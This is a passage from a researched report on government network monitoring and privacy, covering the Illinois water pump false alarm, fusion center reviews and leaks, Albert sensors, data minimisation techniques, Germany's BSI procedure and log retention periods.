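| November 8 | The repairman and the district | Nobody established what the June session had done before passing it on |
| By November 10 | The fusion center | The log gave the account holder's name, but nobody called him |
| November 10 | DHS headquarters | Six offices would have had to approve a DHS report, but this was a state product |
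| November 10 to 16 | The federal control-systems team | It didn't hear of the report for six days |
| After the correction | The fusion center | It investigated who had leaked the report and left the error to other agencies |

The third failure was the worst, because one phone call would have settled the matter. Mimlitz later asked why nobody had made that call, according to the Associated Press (2011). The fourth failure explains why no one felt responsible. The Illinois State Police, who run the center, told Zetter that they only distributed the report and that DHS and other agencies had compiled it. DHS said the center had produced it.

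The report reached Joe Weiss, a security consultant, through a mailing list before federal specialists heard about it. He wrote about it on his blog and read parts of it to KrebsOnSecurity (2011), a security news site. Weiss criticized the federal agencies for failing to warn other utilities. His criticism would have been fair if the attack had been real, because a warning that waits for a full investigation may come too late. A center can avoid that delay by sending a preliminary warning labelled as unconfirmed, but the Illinois report stated a guess as fact.

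The specialists belonged to ICS-CERT, a DHS team that handled attacks on industrial control systems. They asked the center for its evidence, received a log file that didn't support the claim, and then visited the plant. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on November 23, found no intrusion, no stolen password and no malicious traffic from Russia. It also cleared the contractor of any part in the pump's failure. According to Mimlitz, the control system's logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical fault and contained no sign that anyone had switched the system on and off.

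A signature detector would not have flagged the login unless the address was on a list of known attackers. An anomaly detector with a record of where Mimlitz usually logged in from would probably have raised an alert in June. The alert would have been a benign trigger, because the login was unusual but legitimate, and the district would have received it while someone there still remembered calling Mimlitz. In this respect software would have done better than the people who found the record five months later and were already looking for a culprit.

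But an AI agent could also have repeated the center's mistake. Given only the log entry and the news of a broken pump, it could easily have written the same story in minutes. With the complete logs, it could have seen that the June session changed nothing and that nobody had toggled the system. Collecting more data, however, would not have told it that Mimlitz was on vacation, so an agent that investigates logins needs a way to ask the account's owner and a rule against naming anyone as an intruder until it has done so.

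The case also complicates the argument about how long to keep logs. If the district had deleted its logs after three months, the repairman would have found no Russian address and there would have been no false report. But if the intruder had been real, deleting the logs would have destroyed the evidence.

### A real attack in Minnesota

Fifteen years later, another fusion center warned of attacks on water systems, and this time the attacks were real. In July 2026, hackers got into technology at more than 30 municipal water and wastewater systems in Minnesota. *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (Greenberg, 2026) describes how the Minnesota Fusion Center's alert went out through WaterISAC, the group in which American water utilities share security information. The center reported that the attackers had used remote connections to reach programmable logic controllers,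 the small computers that run pumps and valves. It linked the method to a campaign that CISA had described in April and attributed to hackers affiliated with Iran.

The city of Braham reportedly briefly lost its water plant, and CISA wrote that the attacks had led to boil-water notices. Officials were still investigating who was responsible when CBS News published *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026), and outside researchers disagreed about which Iranian group might be behind the attacks.

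The useful parts of the warning were about equipment and methods. CISA advised utilities to take the controllers off the internet, protect remote access with strong passwords and let only trusted devices connect. A utility can do all of this without knowing anything about a resident or an employee. So a fusion center can contribute to cyber defense, at least as a messenger, without circulating records about people. The Minnesota center had an easier task than the Illinois center, which had only one login and one broken pump to go on. In Minnesota, dozens of systems were failing in similar ways, and CISA had already published a pattern to compare them with.

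### What the Senate found in 2012

In October 2012, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized several cases, including the Illinois report. The subcommittee noted that DHS had repeated the false claim in an intelligence report and a briefing of its own. Its main evidence was a staff review of every intelligence report that DHS officers at fusion centers had drafted from April 2009 through April 2010.

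DHS reviewers cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, or 31%, mostly because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. They raised privacy or civil liberties concerns about 40 of the cancelled drafts. One described a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members on how to behave when police stopped them. Another reported on a reading list from a Muslim community group. DHS kept cancelled drafts for a year or more, even though its own staff had decided against publishing them.

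The reports that passed were often of little use against terrorism. Of 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, the subcommittee could connect only 94 to terrorism in any way. Many of the rest dealt with drug smuggling and other ordinary crime. DHS officers needed only about a week of training before writing such reports about Americans. The department could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers.

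The centers and their allies replied within days. Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012) collected many of the responses. DHS objected that the investigators' data was two to three years old, that the department had already fixed much of what they criticized, and that they had refused to look at relevant intelligence. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, said the centers had helped generate hundreds of tips that led to FBI investigations. He also complained that the investigators hadn't examined the finished reports that Washington analysts wrote from the centers' raw material. Mike Sena, the president of the National Fusion Center Association, said the investigators had made one visit to a center, in 2010.

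Some of these objections are fair. The subcommittee examined only what DHS officers sent to Washington, so it missed the help a center gives to its own state's police. The cancellations also show that headquarters review caught many bad drafts before they went out. But the replies offered little evidence that the centers were effective. Jim Davis, who had led the FBI's Denver office, credited Colorado's center with a significant role in stopping Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway, though the subcommittee thought a state patrol officer had done most of that work. Thomas O'Reilly, a former head of the national suspicious-activity program, said the centers had helped to produce some 25,000 vetted reports in a year, but that figure measures their output rather than their effectiveness.

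O'Reilly also defended using counterterrorism money against street crime by comparing the centers to Interstate 95, which the government built to run from Maine to Florida but local people use for short trips. The comparison also describes secondary use well. Once a state has built a system for a rare and serious threat, the staff will find everyday uses for it, and a cyber log sent to an all-crimes center becomes available for those uses.

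The 31% figure shows what human reviewers may have to catch when an agency rewards its staff for sending in reports. It cannot be used as an error rate for network monitoring, because the drafts were mostly about people and their behavior, and officers, not software, chose what to write up.

### BlueLeaks and the Maine center

In June 2020, Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked documents, released 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police organisations, many of them fusion centers. The release, known as BlueLeaks, let outsiders see what the centers kept. The National Fusion Center Association confirmed in an internal alert that the files went back to 1996. They included names, phone numbers, email addresses, pictures of suspects and some bank details. *The Intercept* found personal data on about 700,000 police officers in the files.

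The intruder had apparently used a stolen customer account at Netsential, a Texas company that hosted the centers' websites, and then abused the upload feature. The breach exposed hundreds of agencies because they had all stored their files with Netsential.

Many of the files were police bulletins, training records and requests for information. Some were suspicious activity reports about people who had done nothing illegal. In one case, a student emailed a California lawyer looking for legal help for protesters, and the lawyer reported the student to a local prosecutor's office. An investigator there passed the report to the Northern California fusion center. The student didn't know about the report, so had no chance to correct it.

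BlueLeaks is better evidence of the risk of storing sensitive data than of how cyber defense teams behave, because it contains little of the network telemetry those teams collect. The centers had told their members to protect sensitive information, yet they kept more than twenty years of it where someone could reach it through a single account. Flow records or decrypted traffic in the same store would have leaked too. A leak also affects people whom no analyst ever looked up, and rules on searching can't prevent that.

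A month before BlueLeaks, George Loder, a state trooper who had worked with an FBI task force, sued his superiors in federal court. He alleged that Maine's fusion center, the Maine Information and Analysis Center, had kept unlawful records on people who had applied to buy guns, opponents of a power line, and staff of a summer camp for young people from countries in conflict. He also alleged that his superiors had moved him out of his job after he complained.

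State police denied breaking the law. In December 2022 a jury found that they had retaliated against Loder and awarded him $300,000. The case was about how police treated a whistleblower, so the verdict didn't establish that the records were illegal. Maine's House had voted in 2021 to close the center, but the Senate refused.

Loder could complain because he worked alongside the people who ran the databases. A power-line protester or a gun buyer could not have known enough to sue. Automated searches could make such complaints rarer. An analyst who finds a request improper can refuse or report it, as Loder did, but an AI agent that answers the same request may leave only a log entry, which someone would have to read to notice the problem.

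### Albert sensors on election networks

American states and counties can also monitor their networks with a sensor called Albert, without sending the data to a police office first. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit in New York State, runs it. Many states and counties installed Albert after Russian hackers probed American election systems in 2016, and CISA paid for many of the sensors.

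Like the second version of EINSTEIN, Albert makes flow records and checks a copy of the traffic for signatures. The nonprofit's analysts review alerts around the clock and call the county if something seems wrong. They also keep the flow records, so when they learn of a new attacker, they can check which members that attacker has already contacted. The nonprofit passes threat information to its other members and to CISA.

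Albert can't count votes, and it can't alter the traffic because it receives only a copy. But an election office often shares a network with the rest of the county government, so the sensor may record that a home address connected to the county's website, or that someone in a county office connected to the Alcoholics Anonymous website at lunch. The flow record alone wouldn't name the employee, but the county could identify them from its own logs.

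In 2022 commissioners in Ferry County, a rural and mostly Republican county in Washington State, removed their sensor, and some nearby counties did the same. Their reasons were distrust after the 2020 election, worry about an outside body with federal ties holding county data, and doubt that the sensor helped. Some claims about the sensors were false, including that they could interfere with elections. But it was reasonable to ask who receives the data and, given the limits of signature detection, to doubt the benefit. Removing the sensors still left the counties with less protection, and there is no sign that anyone had misused their records.

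The arrangement has a privacy advantage over a fusion center because the nonprofit's analysts have no arrest powers or criminal cases to solve, and they don't share a room with people who do. Police who want a flow record have to ask for it, which at least gives someone a chance to refuse. A county can also leave the arrangement, as Ferry County did, but residents who contact a participating county can't opt out of the monitoring.

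The federal government withdrew much of its support in 2025. Early that year, CISA stopped funding the election security group at the Center for Internet Security and cut about $10 million a year from the nonprofit's work for states and localities. It let the remaining agreement end on September 30, and the nonprofit began to charge for membership. The nonprofit still sells Albert, so the cuts changed who pays for it more than what it records. A large state can probably afford the service, but a poor county may have to do without or turn to its state government, which in some states provides cyber help through a fusion center. In those states, the cuts could move network data closer to the police, though there are no figures yet on how often this has happened.

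### Fusion centers in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 DHS planned to cut its intelligence office, which assigns officers to fusion centers, from about 1,000 people to 275, but it paused the plan after police organisations objected. Federal offices that reviewed civil liberties complaints lost staff that year. Each center has a privacy policy, because DHS grants require one, but in most states the center itself or its parent police agency enforces it.

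Political pressure on the centers has grown. In September 2025 President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. Patel (2026) argues in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that the memorandum has turned the post-9/11 cooperation between federal, state and local police against the administration's political opponents. Sledge (2026) reports in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* that local police accused a legal assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Senator Joseph McCarthy had targeted the same group in the 1950s. Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* that Philadelphia police scanned social media for posts against AI data centers.

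A threat to a data center could be a legitimate concern for whoever protects it, but opposing its construction is political activity. These examples come from social media and police bulletins, and none shows that anyone searched network logs for protesters. They do show how quickly a new president can change what counts as a threat. A county that sent its logs to a fusion center in 2024 for cyber defense had no say in what the center would look for two years later.

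AI is spreading in the work around fusion centers, although little is public about what each center uses. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes software for real-time crime centers, where police can combine immense amounts of data. These are usually local police operations, separate from fusion centers, but the software similarly joins records from many sources. *The Post-9/11 Surveillance Payday* (McQuade and Vogel, 2026) traces the growth of this industry to homeland security and puts its profits in the billions of dollars a year. If that is right, companies have a reason to sell an agency more ways to search the data it already has, whatever the data was collected for.

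DHS publishes more about its own tools. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that 86 of the 238 AI uses in the department's inventory for 2025 served law enforcement, including systems for processing tips to the immigration enforcement agency and for analysing social media. The department classed 35 of the 86 as "high impact", meaning their output can be a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The inventory is not fully reliable, since the department's inspector general found that an earlier one omitted 66 uses. It also doesn't cover tools that states buy for themselves.

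Tip processing matters most for the fusion centers, because it automates the step where the Illinois report went wrong. Software could improve that step by holding back a report until someone had contacted the account's owner, or by marking every claim that the logs didn't support. It could also just help officers write more reports. The 610 drafts in the Senate's sample came to about 47 a month, few enough for people at headquarters to read. If AI tools drafted a thousand reports a day and 31% of them deserved cancelling, as in 2009 and 2010, reviewers would need to catch about 300 bad reports every day.

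## Collecting less and deleting sooner

Reviewers would have fewer bad reports to catch if report writers received less data about individuals. Data minimization means collecting, keeping and showing only the data needed for a stated purpose. A defender can apply it at five points between the sensor and the analyst's screen, then delete the remaining data after a set time.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | How someone could undo it |
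|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping payloads | Whole packets | Headers | Not from the stored copy, but the operator can stop dropping them |
| Sampling | All packets | 1 packet in n | Not for past traffic, but the operator can change n |
| Pseudonymizing addresses | Real IP addresses | Codes | With the key, or by recognizing a machine's habits |
| Removing personal data automatically | Text with names in it | Text without the names the software found | From the original, if anyone kept it |
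| Staged access | Coded records and an alert | The identity behind one code | Through the same approval, if it becomes routine |

### Headers without content

Every packet starts with headers, which contain delivery details such as addresses and port numbers. The rest is the payload, which holds the content. A sensor can keep the headers and discard the payload before writing anything to disk.

*CHAMALEONET* (Wang, Cornacchia et al., 2025) describes a monitoring system that removes message text inside a network switch, so the computer that runs the detector never receives it. The system has run on a university campus network for more than a year. The switch receives a copy of the traffic that crosses the campus border. Before passing a packet on, it removes everything after the port numbers and similar transport details. If it doesn't recognize the protocol, it cuts the packet at a preset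 length.

Without payloads, a detector can't match signatures against content, so it would miss the attachment called freepics.exe in the EINSTEIN example. Dropping payloads matters most at a gateway that decrypts traffic, where it gives up the most evidence and does the most for privacy. It has little effect on either on a public backbone, because most content there is encrypted.

Nobody can rebuild a message from its headers, but the headers still show the server's address and the size and direction of each packet. Guan and colleagues recognized websites from packet sizes and directions alone. The operator can also turn the protection off. When ChamaleoNet poses as an unused machine to see what attackers will send it, the switch leaves that machine's address and payloads intact.

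### What sampling hides

Busy networks often record only a random sample of packets. If a sensor keeps 1 packet in n, it skips any given packet with probability 1 − 1/n. It skips all k packets of a connection with probability (1 − 1/n)^k, so the chance that at least one of them enters the sample is:

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

| Packets in the connection | Keeping 1 in 100 | Keeping 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
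| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.99% |

Sampling hides attacks that need few packets. In the NCSA break-in, the hijacked server scanned 250 outside machines. If each probe was a single packet and the center had kept 1 packet in 1,000, it would have had a 22% chance of recording even one probe. Anyone would need to see at least two to suspect a scan, and the chance of recording that many would have been under 3%. A login with a stolen password may take only a few dozen packets, so it is also easy to miss.

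Large attacks remain visible in the sample. A thief who copies a gigabyte of data sends roughly 700,000 full-sized packets, and about 700 of them are sampled. A flood of traffic meant to knock a website offline is just as visible.

Slow attacks fall in between. Suppose an infected laptop contacts its control server every hour and exchanges ten packets each time. The sample has about a 21% chance of including any of that traffic on a given day. Over a month, it would include about seven of the packets, which is enough to show that the laptop contacted the server but too few to reveal the hourly pattern that often exposes such malware.

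The same arithmetic applies to innocent people. If an employee's lunchtime visit to the Alcoholics Anonymous website takes 200 packets, it has an 18% chance of leaving a trace. If the employee visits every week for a year, the chance of leaving no trace is about 1 in 33,000. Sampling protects a single visit much better than it protects a habit, which reveals more about the person.

An operator can instead sample connections and keep every packet of the ones it selects, so short connections are as likely to appear as long ones. Keeping 1 connection in 10 would have captured about 25 of the 250 probes, but also some people's visits in full.

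### Keeping only what nobody answered

Random sampling discards evidence of attacks and of ordinary activity in the same proportion. ChamaleoNet instead selects packets that get no reply. These are more common in attacks because a scanner tries many addresses where no machine will answer, while most ordinary connections get a reply.

The detector holds the first packet of each new connection for one second. If a reply comes, the detector discards the packet and signals the switch to drop the rest of the connection. If no reply comes, the system keeps the packet. In the campus measurements, one second was long enough to recognize more than 99.9% of answered incoming connections and 99.8% of answered outgoing ones.

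The switch dropped 90% of the traffic before it reached the detector. Most of the remaining 10% also belonged to answered connections, so the system kept roughly 0.7% of all packets, based on throughput figures from Wang and colleagues.

That small share was still useful. The system recorded about 17,000 outside senders in an average hour. It also found campus machines scanning the internet and campus DNS servers repeatedly querying a few unresponsive servers in Iran, China and India, perhaps on behalf of infected computers. The researchers reported both to the university's security team.

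But ChamaleoNet discards any attack in which the other side replies. At NCSA the intruder logged in to a server that answered, so ChamaleoNet would have missed the break-in, as well as the quieter attacks there that relied on stolen accounts. It would probably have caught part of the scan that followed the break-in. An attacker who controls both ends of a connection can also evade the filter by faking a reply. The filter sometimes drops unanswered packets by mistake, about 5% of them in a stress test with the campus settings.

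The system also creates a new kind of record, a list of active campus addresses, to tell whether a scan hit a working machine or an empty address. It resets the list every minute and sends the changes to the data store. For an office computer with its own address, a stored history of those changes would show roughly when someone was at work. The operator can avoid this by deleting the changes once they are no longer needed.

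### Codes in place of addresses

Pseudonymization means replacing identifiers with codes that can be reversed only with a separately held key. The simplest method for IP addresses is to give each one a random code. An analyst can still count a machine's connections, but can't tell that forty infected machines belong to the same department, because their codes are unrelated.

Prefix-preserving pseudonymization keeps that information. An IP address in the older and still common format is a string of 32 bits, and neighboring machines usually share the first part of it, the prefix. The method guarantees that if two real addresses have the same first 25 bits, their codes also have the same first 25 bits. Crypto-PAn, the best-known version, dates from 2002. It works through the address from left to right:

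code bit i = address bit i ⊕ f(key, all earlier address bits)

Here f is a secret function that returns 0 or 1, and ⊕ means that the bit flips when f returns 1. Two addresses that begin with the same bits get the same flips until they differ. For example, 192.0.2.17 might become 198.51.100.201, and its neighbor 192.0.2.90 might become 198.51.100.130.

An analyst working with the codes can still see scans across a network and infections spreading between neighboring machines. But the analyst can't look the codes up in lists of known malicious addresses or in address-location databases unless the key holder translates them. ChamaleoNet avoids part of this problem by masking only the campus's own addresses and leaving outside ones readable.

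Preserving prefixes also makes the codes easier to break. Someone with access to the coded data could send a distinctive series of packets to 192.0.2.17, find the same series in the data and learn that machine's code. The neighbor's code matches it for 25 bits and then differs, which also reveals the first 26 bits of the neighbor's real address. That leaves 64 possible addresses for the neighbor out of about 4.3 billion.

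ChamaleoNet's own masking is weaker. It combines each address with a secret key that varies only with the address's last byte, and on this campus 134 addresses share each possible last byte. Anyone who works out one real address can unmask the 133 others that share its last byte. Wang and colleagues call the method simple and say an operator could use a stronger one. They assume the people handling the data are "honest but curious", meaning they won't depart from their assigned task. Secondary use is such a departure, so this masking offers little protection against it.

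Even with strong encryption, a code that stays the same for months builds up a history of a person's habits, and Wicinski's example shows that lookups alone can often link a person from one day to the next. An operator can break up the history by changing the key every day, but then an infected laptop that contacts its controller once a day looks, over a month, like thirty different laptops with one odd connection each.

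### Software that looks for names

Reports and logs also contain personal details in free text, such as a name in an email subject or a username in a file path. Software can flag or remove suspected personal details before an agency passes the text on.

CISA uses a tool called Automated PII Detection to avoid unnecessarily sharing personally identifiable information (PII) from the threat reports it receives from companies and other partners. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared the tool with 11 practices for responsible use of AI. DHS had fully adopted four, adopted five to varying degrees and left out two. It had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether that data was reliable.

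This was the only cybersecurity tool GAO could assess. DHS's public inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials admitted that the other wasn't AI.

GAO made eight recommendations and has closed all of them as implemented, based on steps DHS took between September 2024 and January 2025. CISA now tracks how often the tool flags something, how often those flags are wrong, and how long a report takes to go out. It also tests the tool on sample names and numbers in various formats. Its privacy office reviews the system twice a year.

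These are real improvements, but GAO's account of them contains no error rates. CISA's testing procedures list the tool's reliance on human review as a limitation. That review matters because software with a small miss rate can still miss many names. If it catches 98% of the names in 50,000 reports that each contain one, it misses 1,000.

Removing too much also causes problems. A phishing email may come from an address that contains a real person's name, and other defenders need that address to block the sender. If the software deletes the address, the warning becomes less useful, or it goes out later because a reviewer has to put the address back.

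The tool also runs only after CISA receives the report, so CISA already has the name when the software finds it. If CISA keeps the original report, someone with access can read what the software removed from the shared version. The 2015 information-sharing act requires companies to remove personal information before the report reaches the government, which protects people better.

### Germany's staged procedure

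Staged access lets analysts work with codes and learn an identity only when an alert justifies it. This causes delay, because an analyst who sees only a code doesn't know whom to call, and the Illinois water pump case needed a call.

The protection also depends on how often alerts occur. Since most alerts are false, a sensible rule requires more than an alert before anyone reverses a code.

Germany has such a rule for its federal cyber agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which protects the federal government's networks. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, received the current wording in a 2025 bill. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), the act that replaced the agency's governing law, left that wording unchanged. The procedure has six steps:

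1. Software analyses the government's log data and the traffic at its gateways. Unless a later step allows further use, the BSI must then immediately delete the data beyond recovery.
2. The BSI may store log data for up to 18 months if there are factual signs that it could help against malware or another serious danger. It must replace identities with codes as far as software can do this, and only software may analyse the store.
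3. Once data is more than three months old, the BSI may access it only if it has actual findings that such a danger has affected the federal government.
4. Staff may examine personal data only if specific facts raise a suspicion, for example that the data contains malware. A BSI official who is qualified to serve as a judge has to order the examination.
5. If staff need to reverse a code, the BSI's president or deputy has to order it and document the decision.
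6. After dealing with the attack, the BSI must notify the people whose communications it examined, if it knows who they are or can find out without disproportionate effort. It may leave out people who were barely affected and probably wouldn't want to know.

The procedure is much stricter than EINSTEIN's rules. It distinguishes a suspicion from a confirmed attack, and it makes old records harder to access than new ones. The BSI is also barred from using information about the most private areas of life, or data on matters such as health and religion. A federal employee's visit to the Alcoholics Anonymous website would probably count as health data, so the BSI couldn't use the record even if an analyst came across it.

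These safeguards have gaps. Before codes replace identities in the log data, staff may handle the data by hand to make sure that the automatic analysis works properly. They may also restore identities if a serious fault disrupts the analysis. The approvals in steps 4 and 5 come from inside the agency, and the official who is "qualified to be a judge" is a lawyer on the BSI's staff, not a sitting judge.

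The bigger weakness is that the law treats analysis by software as the less intrusive stage. That made sense when software only compared log entries with a list. An AI agent can follow a user identified only by a code through months of entries and write an account of what that user did. This arguably still counts as automatic analysis, so the agent could complete much of an investigation before anyone had to give an order. A rule for AI agents would have to limit what they may look for, because whether a human reads the data no longer separates a brief check from a full investigation.

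The time limit has grown too. A 2021 reform raised it from three months to 18, and the three-month threshold in step 3 still marks the old limit. In June 2026 the federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed a bill to strengthen cybersecurity, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), which would let the BSI also store web addresses from gateway traffic for 18 months. A web address can show which page someone opened and what they searched for. The bill would also let the president delegate the decision to reverse a code to a legally qualified official, which would make such decisions quicker and probably more common.

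The German government also proposed letting the BSI keep traffic that internet providers redirect to it on its orders for 24 months instead of three. This traffic usually comes from infected machines, many of which belong to private citizens.

Hausding's *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) dates the Bundestag's vote on the bill to November 12. On November 20, dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reported that the upper house had also approved the law. The 2025 rules apply until the new ones take effect.

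### How long intruders stay

A retention cap is the longest an operator may keep data, and a retention floor is the shortest it must keep data. The right length for either depends on how long intruders go unnoticed, because investigators want records from the day of the break-in.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in the attacks it investigated in 2024. The median was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom demand, and 26 days when someone else outside the organization alerted it. A three-month cap on data retention would cover the typical case many times over.

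Spies can stay in a network for longer than its owner keeps logs. In September 2025 Google described suspected Chinese intruders who had remained inside American law firms, software companies and other organizations for an average of 393 days. Investigators often couldn't tell how the intruders had got in, because the victims no longer had logs from that time. In 2024 US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

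The table compares several rules with the 393-day average.

| Rule | Kind | Period | Does it cover day one of a 393-day intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN records, 2014 plan | Cap, with exceptions | 3 years | Yes |
| US order of 2021, most logs | Floor | 30 months | Yes |
| Current US federal baseline | Floor | 1 year | No, it falls 28 days short |
| Germany, coded logs | Cap | 18 months | Yes, if the BSI keeps them that long |
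| Germany, redirected traffic | Cap | 3 months, or 24 in the 2026 bill | Only under the bill |
| Hungary, decrypted packets | Cap | 2 weeks | No |

In August 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to keep most kinds of log searchable for 12 months and in slower storage for another 18. They had to keep full packet captures for only 72 hours. India also sets a minimum retention period, and applies it to private companies.

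An agency required to keep its logs for at least 30 months could still meet a three-year cap, but not the German cap of 18 months. The two governments responded differently to similar attackers. The American order treated missing logs as the main danger, while the German law also treats stored logs as a danger and requires the agency to justify keeping them.

The figures support keeping some records for a long time, but not all of them. The intruders Google described hid mainly in network equipment that can't run endpoint software. Logs from such equipment, and from servers and administrators' accounts, contain a good deal of information about intruders and fairly little about anyone's private life. Records of lookups and web visits from staff laptops reveal much more about people. An operator could reasonably keep equipment and administrator logs for two or three years and browsing records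 for a few weeks.

The drawback of deleting browsing records sooner is that if an intruder got in through a website an employee visited a year ago, the record of that visit would be gone. But investigators could still use the server logs to find out what the intruder did afterwards and which machines need repair.

Anomaly detection gives little reason to keep old browsing records, because a model of normal traffic has to learn from recent ones. Keeping records longer mainly helps with investigations.

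### Copies that remain after deletion

A retention limit usually applies to the main store, and copies elsewhere, such as backups, may last longer. If an agency deletes a log after 18 months but keeps each backup for a year, the log can survive for up to 30 months. One remedy is to encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key at the deadline. Every backup of that day's records then becomes unreadable at once, unless someone has backed up the key too.

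Copies held by partners are harder to delete. DHS automatically passes indicators to several other departments, and a company may send the same report to an industry group, a security vendor and a fusion center. Each recipient has its own rules. BlueLeaks included files that went back to 1996. An agency can't make recipients delete their copies unless the sharing agreement requires it, and it can rarely check whether they complied.

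Analysts also copy records into case files. Under the 2014 plan for EINSTEIN, DHS would destroy routine data after three years but keep incident reports permanently. If an analyst attached a week of an employee's logins to a report, those logins would be kept permanently too.

The newest kind of copy is a model trained on the data, which can remain after the logs are deleted. An anomaly detector, for example, may store a profile of each account's usual working hours, locations and programs. That profile may be an easier way to learn about the person than the logs were. Language models can also memorize parts of their training text. In 2020 researchers got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text.

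An operator can delete a stored profile when it deletes the logs. Removing one person's records from a large trained model is much harder and may require retraining the model without them. The FTC ordered Avast to delete its algorithms only after the harm was done. A retention cap for a monitoring system could instead set an expiry date for each model in advance, tied to its oldest training data.

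### The objection that deletion destroys evidence

Deletion can remove evidence of old intrusions. *Intelligent Forensics in Next-Generation Mobile Networks* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems built to detect attacks in real time don't preserve the evidence that a later investigation needs. Its example is the 2019 theft of customer data from Capital One, an American bank, which investigators had to reconstruct by combining security alerts, records of who had used which credentials, and logs of access to cloud storage. The bank learned of the theft from an outsider's tip about four months after it happened, so if logs had been kept for only three months, many of the ones investigators needed would already have been gone.

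Deleting data sooner can hinder security research and remove evidence of official misuse. Both objections came up in 2014, when DHS planned to destroy EINSTEIN records once they were three years old. Nextgov's *DHS Set to Destroy Governmentwide Network Surveillance Records* reported that the department saw "quickly diminishing value" in most of the data. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, disagreed because he thought the records would be very valuable for research. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors malicious activity on the internet, kept its own observations for 12 years.

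Ginger McCall of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said agencies generally shouldn't keep data about what users do. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that deletion usually helps privacy, but he told Nextgov that it might also destroy the data auditors would need to judge whether the system worked.

The objection about old intrusions is strong against a short retention limit on all records, but weaker against a limit that allows holds. Under a hold, an operator that discovers an attack immediately copies the relevant records and keeps them until the investigation ends. This works when someone finds the attack before the records are deleted. It doesn't help with an intrusion that goes undetected for five years, though few current rules would help there either.

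Ullrich's research mostly needs data about attackers. An agency can keep the addresses that scanned its networks, the ports they tried and the malware they sent, and delete the rest. The unanswered traffic that ChamaleoNet stores is already close to this, since much of it comes from outside scanners.

Tien's point is harder to answer. To show that a sensor captured private emails it had no reason to capture, an auditor needs to see what it captured. But the auditor doesn't need all of it. The department could seal a random sample of captures, give the key to an outside body and delete the rest on time. If 1% of captures broke the rules, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them with a probability of 95%, by the same formula that applies to packets:

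1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.95

A sample like this would catch a badly written rule that affects thousands of people, but it would almost certainly miss an official who looked up a former spouse once. To catch that, the operator has to log every search and keep the log longer than the data that was searched. The log mostly records what officials did, but an entry may also include the name of the person they looked up, so access to the log needs limits too.

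## Analysing data on the device instead of in a central store

On-device analysis runs the detector where the data arises, so only a result leaves the device and the central store holds less. This limits misuse, such as an official looking up a former spouse, because that requires a store to search. The approach suits endpoints well, since endpoint records alone were enough to prove most of the attack actions in APTInvestBench.

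Four designs keep the raw data out of other people's hands, though each still leaks something.

| Design | What leaves the device | Known leak |
|---|---|---|
| Local detector | An alert | The alert can reveal what the person was doing |
| Private lookup | Part of a scrambled web address, through a relay | The list's operator can often guess the site, but not who visited it |
| Federated learning | Changes to a shared model | Someone may rebuild training records from the changes |
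| Inspection of encrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic with encrypted search tokens or a proof | With tokens, the inspector learns of every match; with a proof, only whether the traffic follows the rules |

### Detectors that send only alerts

A detector on the device reads files, messages or traffic, scores each item and keeps no copy of it. If a score is high enough, the detector warns the user or alerts a security team.

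Google's scam detection for phone calls, which reached US Pixel users in March 2025, only warns the user. A small language model on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer. According to Google, the phone neither stores the audio nor sends it to the company, and the feature is off by default. Google's announcement didn't include rates of missed scams or false warnings, so outsiders can't compare the detector's accuracy with that of a central one.

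Chrome's protection against fake technical-support pages, introduced in May 2025, uses a model in the browser to assess the purpose of a suspicious page. Chrome then sends that assessment to Google, whose servers determine whether to warn the user.

The effect of a false alert depends heavily on who receives it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless calls and a person makes five calls a day. That person gets a false warning about every 200 days, which is a small nuisance. If 100 million phones sent the same alerts to a central office, the office would receive 500,000 false reports about people's calls every day.

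An alert that names both the employee and the infected site reveals that the employee visited the site, so the laptop could report the two separately.

Cameras and thermostats usually can't run a detector, so Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework*, proposes putting one in the gateway of a home, school or clinic. The detector would examine packet headers and flows, explain to an administrator why it flagged a device, and slow or block that device for a limited time. It would have extra safeguards against mistakenly blocking a medical monitor. Tolay reports no measurements, so it is unclear whether a cheap gateway could do this fast enough.

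### Keeping server records in-house

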